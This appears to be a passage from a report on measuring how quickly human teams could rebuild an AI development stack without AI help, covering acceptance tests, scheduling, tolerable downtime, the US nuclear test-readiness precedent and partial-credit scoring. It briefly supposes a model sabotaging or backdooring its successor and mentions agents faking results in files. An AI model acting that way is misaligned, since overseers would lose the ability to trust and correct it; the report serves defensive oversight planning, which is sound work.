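When people work twice as fast, elapsed time falls by 50% for the planted fault, 3% for retraining and 36% for the documents-only rebuild. No fixed conversion factor could put these results on one scale, because skill affects elapsed time by a different amount in each. A company that took 60 days to retrain a model could be much worse at rebuilding software than one that took 200 days to rebuild from documents alone.

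Bartock and colleagues warn that comparing recovery metrics can mislead even within a single organisation. For human rebuilds, the minimum precaution is to compare only results with the same starting state, hardware and acceptance test.

### The acceptance test

The test has to cover function, quality and computing use, because a system can do well on two of these and still be unusable. Each part has to do its job. For example, training has to resume after the tester switches off a machine, and the serving software has to handle a set number of requests at once. The model's answers have to be good enough, and training and answering can't use far more computing than before.

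Hardware tests already commonly use a fixed quality as the finish line. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes an industry consortium's contests, which measure how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set score. The organisers repeat each measurement, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. The results still vary by very roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others. A company can't use repeated runs to average out chance in a human rebuild, because each repeat could take months and the team would know more the next time.

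The quality target also needs a tolerance, because training the same model again never gives exactly the same result. A random number called the seed can change the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a 3-billion-weight model trained three times with only the seed changed. A rebuild team that had to match 54.5 would probably fail even with a perfect copy of the original code.

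A standard statistical formula, the lower limit of a prediction interval, turns such runs into a pass mark:

pass mark = m − k × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the original stack's runs, s is their standard deviation and n is their number. The factor k depends on n and on how often a faithful copy should pass. For the three runs, m is 54.27 and s is about 0.25. If a faithful copy should pass 95% of the time, k is 2.92 and the pass mark is about 53.4. More reference runs allow a stricter test. With ten runs of the same average and spread, k would fall to 1.83 and the pass mark would rise to about 53.8.

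The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they don't always. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Most runs behaved very consistently, but a few were outliers. Three reference runs could easily include no outliers, and a rebuild team could get one by chance, without making a mistake.

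Repeating only the end of a training run would give too narrow a tolerance. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished it three times with different data. The average scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the three models shared the first 90% of their training. A rebuilt model would share no training with the original.

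Scores on individual tasks also varied more than the average score did. On one set of common-sense questions, they ranged from 63.1 to 64.8 in those three runs. A faithful copy with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tasks would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. A strict mark for the average and looser marks for individual tasks would therefore be better.

Post-training needs its own reference runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating a fine-tuning run, which is a short period of extra training on chosen examples, and changing only the random seed. The variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that the usual error bars show. Testing one finished model on more questions narrows those error bars but doesn't show how the next training run will turn out.

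These tolerances only account for chance. An organisation might accept a larger drop in quality after a disaster, but it should decide before the test begins how large a drop it can bear.

Benchmark tests can also miss serving faults, as Anthropic's tests did in August 2025. As part of the functional checks, the tester should therefore examine a large sample of answers for problems such as stray characters and broken code. If the old system still runs, as it would in a planned test, the tester can send both systems the same requests and compare the answers.

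The limit on a rebuild's cost can be a multiple of the original cost. At $2 per GPU-hour, the Olmo 3 report puts its 56 days of computing at $2.75 million, so a limit of 1.25 times that would allow about $3.4 million, or 70 days on the same cluster. Without a limit, a team could skip the difficult work of making its software efficient and still pass.

Someone outside the team should hold the test that defines the finish line, including the code that runs it. Otherwise an event that destroys the stack could destroy the test too. The team can know the pass marks, but it shouldn't see the exact questions, because it could train the model on them.

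### An example stack

Suppose a tester divides a small AI stack into five components and sets a target time for each. Only documents survive, and the test model is small enough to train in a few days, so the targets include time for training runs. Work on the data pipeline and the cluster software starts at the same time, and the other three components follow in order.

| Component | Target | Planned days | Example of a check |
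|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 20 days | 0 to 20 | Filters a stored sample of text almost exactly as the old one did |
| Cluster software | 15 days | 0 to 15 | Restarts a job after the tester switches off a machine |
| Training code | 30 days | 20 to 50 | Trains the test model to its pass mark |
| Post-training | 25 days | 50 to 75 | Turns that model into an assistant that follows instructions well enough |
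| Serving software | 10 days | 75 to 85 | Answers a steady flow of requests within the cost limit |

The five targets add up to 100 component-days, but the plan takes only 85 days from start to finish:

max(20, 15) + 30 + 25 + 10 = 85

The longest chain runs through the data pipeline, training code, post-training and serving software. Cluster software can run up to five days late without delaying the finish. If it took 18 days instead of 15, the finish would not move, but if it took 22, the rebuild would take two days longer, or 87 days in total. Any two-day delay in the training code would push the finish back by two days.

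Several people may work on each component, so component-days differ from person-days. A team could also change the order of work by testing its serving software on a public model while others were still writing the training code, which would make the longest chain 75 days. The tester has to fix the permitted order beforehand so that better scheduling isn't mistaken for better engineering.

Each component needs its own test, in addition to the test for the whole stack. Bartock and colleagues describe recovery as a gradient, with different parts at different stages, and recommend defining milestones. The component tests provide those milestones, so that a rebuild that never finishes can still be scored.

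### A record sheet

Bartock and colleagues also caution that collecting metrics can get in the way of recovery, and suggest collecting the data automatically as people work. Software can log most of the times below. The example entries describe an invented team that meets every target in the example stack. Four people work on each component for eight hours a day. For eight of the 85 days, everyone is waiting for a training run.

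| Item | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Date, time and who authorised it | 1 March, 09:00, head of infrastructure |
| Finish | When the last check succeeded | 25 May, 09:00 |
| Elapsed time | Finish minus start | 85 days |
| Waits | Days with nobody working, by reason | Training runs, 8 days |
| Working time | Hours with at least one person working | 616 h |
| Person-hours | Everyone's hours added together | 2,944 |
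| AI access | Tools blocked, how the tester checked, models left in the stack | All assistants blocked; network logs checked; one text filter left in |
| Surviving material | Age of each item, and whether staff trust it | Documents, 2 months, trusted; no code, weights or processed data |
| Hardware | Type, amount and readiness | 64 GPUs, working at the start |
| Team knowledge | Components someone on the team has worked on by hand in the past year | 2 of 5 |
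| Test version | Date fixed and who holds it | 10 February, outside tester |
| Quality | Pass mark and score | 53.4 needed, 53.9 reached |
| Cost | Limit and result, compared with the old stack | 1.25 times allowed, 1.1 times reached |
| Attempts | Number allowed and used | 4 allowed, 3 used, last two passed |
| Component times | Days from start to pass for each | 20, 15, 30, 25, 10 |
| Exceptions | Any rule the team or tester broke | None |

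## How long is too long, and who has set such a target before?

In the example, the team took 85 days to restore the stack. Whether that is fast enough depends on what the organisation has to do without in the meantime. Disaster planners have a method for working out how long is too long. Governments have also set several such limits, including one measured in months for an ability that nobody was using.

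### From tolerable downtime to a rebuild target

NIST's method begins with a business impact analysis, which Swanson and colleagues divide into three steps. First, staff list the processes that a system supports and agree with managers on a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) for each. They then list what each process needs to resume, including people, premises, records and machines. Finally, they decide which parts to restore first.

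Subtracting the time needed to catch up on delayed work gives the recovery time objective (RTO):

RTO = MTD − time to catch up afterwards

A human rebuild needs a further subtraction that is not in NIST's guide. Time to reconstitute doesn't include the wait before the team starts, so that has to come off as well:

longest acceptable rebuild = RTO − time before the team starts

The longest acceptable rebuild time can vary widely, as two invented cases show. In one, a developer's serving software fails, and managers judge that customers who depend on the model could cope without it for 24 hours. In the other, a developer suspects its best model of sabotaging work on a replacement, so the company stops using AI for that work. Customers switch to an older model that staff still trust, and managers think the company could survive for a year without a new model.

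| | Failed model service | Distrusted model |
|---|---|---|
| MTD | 24 h | 365 days |
| Catching up afterwards | 4 h, for delayed requests | 60 days, for safety tests and release |
| RTO | 20 h | 305 days |
| Time before the team starts | 2 h | 30 days |
| Longest acceptable rebuild | 18 h | 275 days |

The second limit is about 370 times the first. One target for "the AI stack" would therefore be useless, even within a single company.

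Eighteen hours is too short for people to write serving software from documents, a task with a 10-day target in the example stack. If an organisation can't meet its recovery time objective (RTO) and can't extend its maximum tolerable downtime (MTD), Swanson and colleagues advise it to record the problem and plan how to reduce it. Here it would be sensible to keep a spare copy of the software or arrange for another model to take over. People would still need to repair faults that affected both copies.

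The 275 days leave time to rebuild. The 85-day example fits easily, although its test model was small. Meta's rebuild would barely fit if it took nine months, as the company's announcement suggests, and Meta's engineers probably had AI help.

The one-year MTD is much harder to defend than the subtraction. If competitors kept using AI, the developer would fall further behind every month, and its managers might bring the suspect model back before anyone had cleared it. Their estimate of the MTD is therefore partly a guess about how long they would resist that pressure. The MTD would also have to be far shorter if customers were still using the suspect model, because each day of delay would expose those customers to more risk.

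### How much to pay for a faster rebuild

Meeting the limit is the minimum, and a faster recovery may be worth paying for. Swanson and colleagues draw one curve for the cost of an outage, which rises as the outage gets longer, and another for the cost of being able to recover, which falls as the organisation accepts a slower recovery. Tape backups are cheaper than a mirrored system, which keeps a second copy running, but recovering from them takes longer. The guide places the best RTO where the curves cross.

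The total cost is lowest when waiting slightly longer would add as much to the outage cost as it saved on recovery, which isn't always where the two cost curves cross. Suppose an outage costs $1 million a day, and the ability to recover within t days costs $8 million divided by t². The curves cross at two days, for a total of $4 million, but recovering in two and a half days would bring the total down to about $3.8 million.

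The chart also leaves out how likely the outage is. This matters a great deal for human rebuilds, because a developer would pay for readiness every year and might never use it. The usual expected-cost calculation fills the gap:

expected yearly cost = yearly cost of readiness + p × loss during a rebuild

Here p is the chance in any year that people have to rebuild without AI. In the invented figures below, each day of rebuilding costs the company $2 million.

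| Preparation | Yearly cost | Rebuild time | Loss if needed | Expected yearly cost, p = 2% | Expected yearly cost, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 600 days | $1,200m | $24m | $120m |
| Up-to-date documents and a yearly drill | $5m | 250 days | $500m | $15m | $55m |
| A permanent team that works without AI | $30m | 90 days | $180m | $33.6m | $48m |

The yearly drill is the best value when p is 2%, and the permanent team becomes cheaper once p passes about 8%. If p were 0.5%, doing nothing would cost least, but a 600-day rebuild would exceed the 275-day limit. The company would then have to pay for the drill or admit that it could tolerate a longer wait than it had said.

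Nobody has a reliable figure for p. UK financial regulators avoid a similar difficulty by telling banks to assume that a disruption has already happened. Each bank then sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption to an important service that the bank could tolerate, measured at least partly in time. The rules took effect in March 2022, and banks had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

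Banks generally choose their own figures, so an AI developer has no standard number to adopt. But the regulators expect banks to consider harm to customers and to the financial system. A developer that set its MTD by lost revenue alone could easily choose a limit that suited its shareholders but left everyone else exposed to harm.

### Twelve hours, thirty days and seventy-two hours

The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024) from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) requires US federal agencies to resume every essential function within 12 hours of activating their continuity plans. They must then keep those functions going for at least 30 days, or until normal operations return. The older NIST guide described the same period as "up to 30 days", which read like a maximum rather than a minimum.

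Agencies can hope to meet the 12-hour deadline because they prepare in advance, for example by equipping a second site or training another office to take over, so the deadline is little guide to how fast anyone could rebuild a lost system. The 30-day figure is more useful to an AI developer because it is about how long a substitute has to last. If a company could run safely on an older model for 30 days but needed 85 to rebuild, it would have nothing suitable to run for the remaining 55 days.

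FEMA also tells agencies to set recovery times for skilled staff. In its example, an agency needs four licensed civil engineers with security clearance and experience inspecting roads and bridges to be at the alternate site within eight hours. An AI developer could similarly require that six engineers who have worked on the training code by hand in the past year be available within two days. It could easily check this from staff records, although having these engineers available doesn't guarantee that they can do the work.

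A proposal written with chemical plants in mind includes targets for operating without AI. A plant would have to show that it could run for 72 hours without AI while staying within agreed error limits. It would also measure its *time to safe manual control*, which is how long staff take to get a unit running stably within prescribed limits after the AI goes off. The suggested target is 30 minutes. Written rules would list the events that require staff to switch the AI off, such as corrupted sensor data, and name who can give the order.

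The proposal includes an imagined exercise in which the operators of a distillation column expect to regain control within 15 to 30 minutes. They take much longer, partly because the AI had been sorting their alarms and newer staff don't know the normal manual settings. The story is plausible, but it isn't evidence, and the 72-hour figure appears to be a round number rather than the result of an impact analysis.

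Both measures concern operating a plant whose ordinary controls and emergency shutdown still work. For an AI developer, a 72-hour drill would be good for finding missing passwords and out-of-date instructions. It would reveal much less about rebuilding, because engineers could put off anything difficult until the drill ended.

### Nuclear test readiness

The closest precedent is American nuclear testing, for which the government set a recovery time even though it hoped never to test again. The last American nuclear test explosion was in 1992. A presidential directive of November 1993 required the Department of Energy to remain able to conduct another within two to three years of an order.

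Within a decade, auditors doubted that the department could meet the target. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration's Test Readiness Program* (2002) reports that the Nevada test site and its contractors had lost nearly half of their experienced staff in five years. Almost half of those who remained could retire within the next five years. At least 36 of 209 key and critical positions could not be filled from existing staff. Several people who had been trained told the auditors that training was no substitute for taking part in a real test.

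The equipment was ageing too. The site had one diagnostic instrument that nobody there could repair, and programmers said that hundreds of programs would need rewriting for newer computers. The site used a computer simulation to check its readiness, but the simulation could only reproduce how people had carried out tests in 1992. An AI developer that estimated its rebuild time from old project plans would make the same mistake of relying on how people used to do the work.

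The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, broadly accepted the findings about staff and equipment. It remained confident that it could test in time, and argued that replacing old instruments before anyone had asked for a particular test would cost a lot and achieve little. The auditors agreed that it shouldn't buy equipment without a specific test in mind, but still wanted a plan for replacing the old instruments.

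Congress then shortened the deadline. *50 USC 2528a* required the Department of Energy to be ready to test within 18 months of an order, starting no later than October 2006. With extra money, NNSA updated its plans, restored instruments and carried out an underground experiment that renewed some of the old skills, according to the department's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011). NNSA was confident that it could respond within 24 months by the 2006 fiscal year, and perhaps sooner for a simple test. By the department's own account, then, it still missed the 18-month requirement for anything complicated.

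Funding fell again after 2006. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of Test Readiness at the Nevada Test Site* (2009) found that readiness had continued to deteriorate. The main contractor had 122 qualified people for 183 positions. Even with 46 of them assigned to more than one job, 34 critical positions stayed empty, and 30 of the 122 had never worked on a nuclear test. The contractor expected the required safety studies alone to take nearly four years, longer than the three-year deadline. The site's managers were still confident of meeting that deadline.

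Two years later the official estimates had held steady or improved because the Department of Energy had changed its assumptions. The department acknowledged that this was "not due to any actual improvement" in equipment or preparation. A task force that included the heads of the three weapons laboratories had decided that a test would happen only in a national emergency, with extra money available and the president waiving safety and environmental rules where necessary. The estimates therefore no longer included safety studies that would have taken four years.

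The new assumptions were reasonable for an emergency, but they made the figures impossible to compare with earlier ones. The estimates also depended heavily on the purpose of the test:

- A very simple test for political purposes would take 6 to 10 months.
- A fully instrumented test to investigate a problem with existing weapons would take 24 to 36 months.
- Tests to develop a new capability might take up to 60 months.

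An AI developer could shorten its official rebuild time in the same way, by assuming that managers would waive security reviews or accept a much weaker model. A target therefore has to specify the task and the rules that still apply. Otherwise, a lower estimate may reflect only a change in assumptions.

The department found a cheaper way to maintain some skills. It relied on experiments it was already running for other reasons, especially underground ones that used plutonium and conventional explosives without starting a nuclear chain reaction. It had conducted 26 of these since 1997. The experiments didn't exercise every skill, and the department couldn't fully evaluate whether newly trained staff were competent. AI developers could similarly reserve some useful work for people to do without AI, which would cost less than a separate rebuilding programme.

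Exchange Monitor reported that by 2020 NNSA had no centrally managed readiness programme, although it still had to be able to test within three years of an order. On 29 October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing to resume. According to *Can the United States Immediately Return to Nuclear Testing?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, an underground test would probably not be possible even within a few months. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* reports that four days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the United States did not intend to conduct explosive nuclear tests.

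In May 2026, Wright still saw no need for nuclear tests, though he and the head of NNSA acknowledged that the president could decide otherwise (Salem, 2026, *Wright*). On 30 September, NNSA (2026) set off chemical rather than nuclear explosives underground in Nevada, to improve its ability to detect small nuclear explosions abroad or at home. More than thirty years after the directive, nobody has checked the two-to-three-year estimate by carrying out the task.

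### Do people need to be able to do this at all?

Very few programmers now write assembly code, the low-level instructions that correspond closely to what a processor does. They write in more readable languages, and a program called a compiler translates their code into those instructions. Most couldn't do this translation by hand, and hardly anyone considers that a dangerous loss. If AI comes to write training code as reliably as compilers translate programs, paying engineers to practise writing it themselves would look like a waste of their time.

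This is a serious objection, and it holds even if the tool occasionally makes errors. A compiler fault caused one of Anthropic's serving bugs, for example, but nobody went back to writing assembly code because of it.

But a rebuild target is for cases where the tool is missing or people no longer trust it, which seldom happens with compilers. They run on the company's own machines, follow fixed rules, and come in several independently written versions. A developer could lose access to a capable model much more easily, for instance through a cyberattack or a government order. Sabotage by a model would also be harder to detect than an ordinary compiler bug, since the model could make harmful code look like good work.

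In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a compiler could secretly add a back door to other programs. It could also insert the code that does this into every new version of itself, so no one could find it by reading the new version's source code. A model that helps to build its replacement could pass on a flaw in a similar way.

The known defence against Thompson's attack partly supports the objection, because it uses a second, independently written compiler to check the first, so nobody has to translate the program by hand. An AI developer could likewise ask another company's model to check or redo the suspect work, which would often be faster than a human rebuild. This approach fails if no other capable model is available, or if staff suspect all of them for the same reason, such as similar training methods.

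The objection is a good reason to keep the target narrow. A developer could require people to be able to rebuild the data pipeline, training code and post-training without AI help, since a suspect model could use these to influence its successor. The developer would have little reason to require this for unrelated software, such as the office booking system.

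## How should a partly finished rebuild be scored?

A rebuild test can easily run out of time. Suppose a company allows 90 days for the example stack, five more than planned. When the test stops, the team has finished the data pipeline in 25 days, the cluster software in 15 and the training code in 45. Post-training is 60% complete, and nobody has started the serving software.

If the rebuild is unfinished after 90 days, the time to reconstitute is known only to exceed 90 days. A pass-or-fail rule scores the team zero after roughly 3,000 person-hours of work, the same as a team that built nothing.

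No published method appears to cover this case. The rules below adapt scoring methods from AI benchmarks, project accounting, earthquake engineering and medical statistics.

### What pass or fail leaves out

Benchmark designers met the same problem when they began giving AI models tasks that take hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 models on 46 long tasks and scored each run from 0 to 1 by how much of the task it completed. Of the 782 runs, 50 reached the pass mark of 0.95 and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491, or 62.8%, made progress that a pass-or-fail rule would have scored as zero. Ninety runs scored between 0.75 and 0.95, so near misses were almost twice as common as passes.

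Ten of the 17 models didn't complete a single task perfectly, so only their partial scores could separate them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same problem, comparing an agent that finishes eight of ten subtasks with an agent that finishes one. Both get zero under pass-or-fail scoring.

These results come from AI models, so they don't show how often people get stuck partway through a rebuild. A benchmark designer can run hundreds of attempts and learn something from the few that pass, but a company might manage only one rebuild test a year. If that test scored zero, the company would have almost nothing to compare with the next one.

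### A tree of small requirements

PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, has one of the most detailed systems of partial credit. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. With help from an author of each paper, they divided a complete replication into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each of the smallest in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves.

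A grader gives each leaf 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the items directly below it, and the same calculation continues up to the top of the tree:

branch score = sum of (weight × item score) ÷ sum of weights

Some leaves of the rubric give credit for code that looks correct, some for code that runs, and some for results that match the paper's. Matching results would be enough to define success, but the other leaves give credit for partial progress. Before grading, Starace and colleagues run the submitted code on a fresh machine, which helps them distinguish results the code produces from numbers the agent wrote into a file itself.

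The same method can explain where a figure like "60% complete" comes from. Suppose the tester divides post-training as follows.

| Part of post-training | Weight | Leaves passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | 2 | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Practice on tasks | 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Quality of the finished assistant | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0% |

The weighted average is (2 × 100% + 2 × 50% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 5 = 60%.

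Without a tree, the tester would have to rely on the team's impression of its progress or on the time spent. Time spent would put post-training at 80% complete, because the team has used 20 of the 25 days it planned. Project accountants avoid this mistake by using earned value, a method that gives credit only for finished work. In an example from the US Government Accountability Office's *What EVM Is*, a contractor has four weeks and $4 million to lay four miles of railway track. After three weeks it has spent $2 million and laid one mile, so the contract counts as 25% complete. Malone and Edwards (2019), in *A Program Manager's Guide to Reliable Subcontractor Reporting*, warn that contractors who use simpler methods, such as reporting the level of effort, can misstate their progress.

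Each tree in PaperBench took several weeks to write and agree on, and grading a single attempt by hand took tens of hours. Starace and colleagues therefore used an AI model as the grader, at about $66 per attempt. A company could also use an AI grader in a planned test, since only the rebuild team has to work without AI. After a real loss of AI, people might have to do the grading too. Using trees with fewer leaves would reduce the work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, averages about 27 checkpoints per task, and ordinary software can check most of them.

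### Scores between a starting point and a reference

Some results don't divide neatly into leaves. Serving software may work correctly but too slowly, or a model may fall a little short of its pass mark. A score can then measure how far the result has moved from a starting point towards a reference:

credit = (result − start) ÷ (reference − start)

The tester counts scores below 0 as 0 and scores above 1 as 1. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) score engineering tasks this way in *OWE-Bench*, setting the reference at the best performance they think attainable. They compare their method to that of RE-Bench, a 2024 set of seven open-ended machine learning engineering tasks.

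A team that begins with only documents has no starting solution to measure from. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) starts its scale at what a random guess or a default recipe would achieve, and that score could be used instead. Suppose guessing scores 25 on the test of model quality and the pass mark is 53.4. A rebuilt model that scores 50 has covered 25 of the 28.4 points, or 88%. The team may still have more than 12% of the work left, because the last few points are often the hardest to gain.

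The choice of scale can matter even more for speed. Suppose a basic version of the serving software takes 16 seconds to answer, the old software took one second, and the rebuilt software takes four. The rebuild has removed 12 of the 15 excess seconds, so it scores 80% on a linear scale. It scores only 50% on a logarithmic scale, because the team has halved the time twice and must halve it twice more to match the old software.

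*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) uses a logarithmic scale for tasks where speed can improve many times over. It gives half marks for matching the reference, to leave room for solutions that beat it, so the four-second version would earn only 25%. A rebuild only needs to match the old stack, so it makes more sense to give full marks for matching the reference. The logarithmic scale is better if each halving of the running time takes about as much work as the last.

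Cole and colleagues caution that their scores allow only rough comparisons between tasks, partly because some of their references may be impossible to reach. A rebuild's reference is known to be reachable because the old stack reached it, but the tester has to measure the old stack's performance before the stack is lost.

### The area of lost function

Earthquake engineers measure recovery by how much a community has to do without, and for how long. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed plotting how well a community functions, from 0% to 100%, against time. The line drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs as repairs proceed. The gap beneath full function is roughly triangular, which gives the method its name, the resilience triangle. A drawing of it from the resilience committee of the Structural Engineers Association of California (SEAOC) compares community function over time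 after an event. The area of the gap is the total loss:

lost function = ∫ (100% − Q(t)) dt

Here Q(t) is the level of function at time t, and the integral runs from the disaster to full recovery.

Scoring a rebuild by lost service can reverse a ranking based on finishing time. Suppose one team restores half of a company's model service on day 20 and the rest on day 100, while another restores all of it on day 80. The first team finishes later, but its company loses the equivalent of 60 days of service (20 days of full loss plus 80 days of half loss), compared with 80 for the second.

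In the day-90 example, there is no serving software, so customers have no service. The triangle becomes a rectangle, with a loss of 90 full days so far, and the partly finished work again gets no credit. If the company had an older model that did 70% of the job, the loss would be only 27 days, even though the rebuild team had done the same work. The area is therefore a poor measure of how well people can rebuild, but it is a good measure of harm to users and should be reported with the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD).

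### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to weight each component is by its target time, which estimates how much work it needs. By day 90 the team has completed 20 + 15 + 30 + (0.6 × 25) = 80 of the 100 target component-days, which gives *effort-weighted credit* of 80%. Person-hours would be a better basis if some components needed larger teams, but in this example four people work on each.

If the tester gave no credit for unfinished components, the score would be 65%. The other 15 points depend entirely on how good the post-training checks are.

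A manager who needs a working model would rather know how much of the schedule remains. The team still has to do 40% of post-training (10 planned days) and all of the serving software (another 10). It has therefore finished 65 of the 85 planned days on the longest chain, which earns a score of 76%. Those 65 planned days took the team 90 days. If the rest goes at the same pace, the rebuild will take about 118 days in total.

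Calculating this credit from the planned days left is safer than giving each component a fixed weight. Cluster software is not on the longest chain, so its fixed weight would be zero, and a team that had finished the data pipeline but hadn't started the cluster software would get 20/85, or 24%. But training can't start without the cluster software, so the team would still have 80 planned days left, and its credit should be 5/85, or 6%.

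The calculation also depends on a correct list of which jobs must wait for others. GAO's *DOD Defense Contract Management Agency* lists a test of the longest chain, or critical path, among the agency's 14 checks on contractors' schedules. The tester should run the same test on the rebuild's schedule before work starts.

PaperBench bases its weights on importance, which may not match difficulty. Importance depends on why the company wants to rebuild the stack. The last two columns below use invented weights for two companies. One has customers waiting for service, and the other is worried that a suspect model has tampered with its own successor.

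| Component | Complete at day 90 | Effort weight | Importance if customers are waiting | Importance if a model is suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 100% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Cluster software | 100% | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Training code | 100% | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Post-training | 60% | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Serving software | 0% | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| **Credit** | | **80%** | **52%** | **83%** |

Both importance scores describe the same 90 days of work. Such scores are useful inside a company that has decided what it fears most, but they would make comparisons between companies almost meaningless. Effort weights are the best default for a published score, although they are also biased because they depend on someone's guess about how long each component should take. Credit along the longest chain is worth reporting too because it measures something different.

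### Recording the parts that nobody finished

Partial credit shows how far the team got. To show how fast it worked, the tester can divide each component's time by its target. The three finished components took 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50 times their targets, and their geometric mean is

(1.25 × 1.00 × 1.50)^(1/3) = 1.23

A geometric mean is suitable for ratios because a component that takes twice its target cancels out one that takes half.

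The other two components also need entries. Post-training was still unfinished after 20 days, when the test stopped, so its full time is a *censored time*, meaning we know only that it is more than 20 days.

| Part | Target | Time recorded at day 90 | Ratio to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 20 days | 25 days | 1.25 |
| Cluster software | 15 days | 15 days | 1.00 |
| Training code | 30 days | 45 days | 1.50 |
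| Post-training | 25 days | More than 20 days | More than 0.80 |
| Serving software | 10 days | Not begun | Unknown |
| Whole stack | 85 days | More than 90 days | More than 1.06 |

Leaving out the unfinished parts usually makes a team look faster than it is, because slow jobs are more likely to be unfinished when time runs out. The example team's score would change with the stopping date, even though its work is the same. If the test had stopped on day 20, the team would look perfect, because it had finished only the cluster software, exactly on target. Its mean ratio would be 1.12 on day 60, and it is 1.23 on day 90. If post-training continues at the same pace, it will take about 33 days, and the mean will rise to 1.26.

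Treating 20 days as the finishing time for post-training would be even worse, because post-training, with a ratio of 0.80, would count as completed early and the mean would fall to 1.11.

A time limit can make measurements of working time misleading. In tests of AI models, Li and colleagues stopped each run after 90 minutes, and one model, MiniMax M3, averaged 90.0 minutes per task while passing only three of the 46. That average reflects the time limit and doesn't show how much longer the model needed.

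If several teams attempt the same component, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics is a better way to handle unfinished attempts. Suppose five teams work on the training code. Three finish, after 30, 40 and 50 days. One has to stop on day 35 because the company needs its chips, and the last is still working when the test ends on day 60. Each time a team finishes, the tester multiplies the estimated share of teams still unfinished by the fraction of the remaining teams that did not finish that day.

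| Day | Teams still working | Teams that finish | Estimated share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 40 | 3 | 1 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |

The estimated share unfinished falls below half on day 50, so the median time is 50 days. The median of the three finished times alone is 40 days. The estimate is very rough with so few teams, but it uses data from all five.

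The method works only if the reason for stopping a team is unrelated to its progress. It would fail for PaperBench's human trial, for example. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning, and arranged three attempts at each of four papers. After a week they graded the attempts and let only the best one for each paper continue. This was a reasonable way to get an expert score, which they label as the best of three attempts. A company that did the same with rebuild teams would learn how fast its best team could be, but not how long a typical team needs.

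An average that covers only finished work must also be labelled as such. *OR-License* (2026), which tests AI agents on planning problems, reports the average quality of workable solutions separately, as a figure conditional on delivering one. Similarly, the ratio of 1.23 covers only the three finished components out of five. A fair entry for the whole test would be: "Unfinished at 90 days; 80% of expected effort complete; 20 planned days left; three finished components at 1.23 times target; post-training over 20 days; serving not begun."

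### When easy parts hide a missing one

Partial credit adds up separate achievements, so a team can get a high score without producing anything usable. If the example team completed everything except the serving software, it would earn 90% of the effort-weighted credit but could not respond to any customers.

On the complex tasks in *RoboLab* (2026), one robot-control model completed only 13.5% of its attempts but had an average score of 0.44. It completed about 20% of its attempts at seven-step tasks but none at tasks with slightly fewer or more steps. Most of the seven-step attempts involved repeatedly putting simple blocks in a bin. A rebuild tree with 20 leaves for nearly identical text filters would make credit easy to earn in the same way.

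In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give AI models a task close to a rebuild from documents. The models have to write a program from its documentation and a working copy that they can run but not read. The researchers count a program as rebuilt only if it passes every hidden test. They also report the share of tests passed, but warn that a single failure can mean the program has a fundamental flaw.

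The usual remedy is a minimum score for each essential part. In AutoLab, for example, Xu and colleagues give a program no credit for speed unless it is faster than the starting version, and solutions to their machine learning tasks must also pass a correctness check. Some audits similarly fail an organisation for one critical gap.

A milder-looking alternative is to combine the components with a geometric mean, though this gives zero if any component is at zero. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric mean across the settings in which it tests a new method, so that success in one can't make up for failure in another. With four components at 100% and one at 10%, an ordinary average gives 82% and a geometric mean gives 63%.

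Both remedies can bring back the problem that partial credit was meant to solve. The day-90 team has not begun the serving software, so a strict minimum or a geometric mean would return its score to zero. A better approach would be to keep the 80% and use the minimum scores only to decide whether the stack is usable. The tester would then report "80% complete, not usable". Someone still has to decide which parts are essential, which may be less obvious for an individual filter than for the whole data pipeline.

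### When parts work alone but not together

A score based on separate tests of each component can miss faults that appear only when the components are combined. For example, language models process text as numbered pieces called tokens. If the data pipeline and the serving software number tokens differently, each can pass a test with its own sample files while the finished assistant produces nonsense.

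Reading the code without running it is an even weaker check. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only whether the code appears correct. For the one model whose scores they compared, the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so the code-only score accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the full score.

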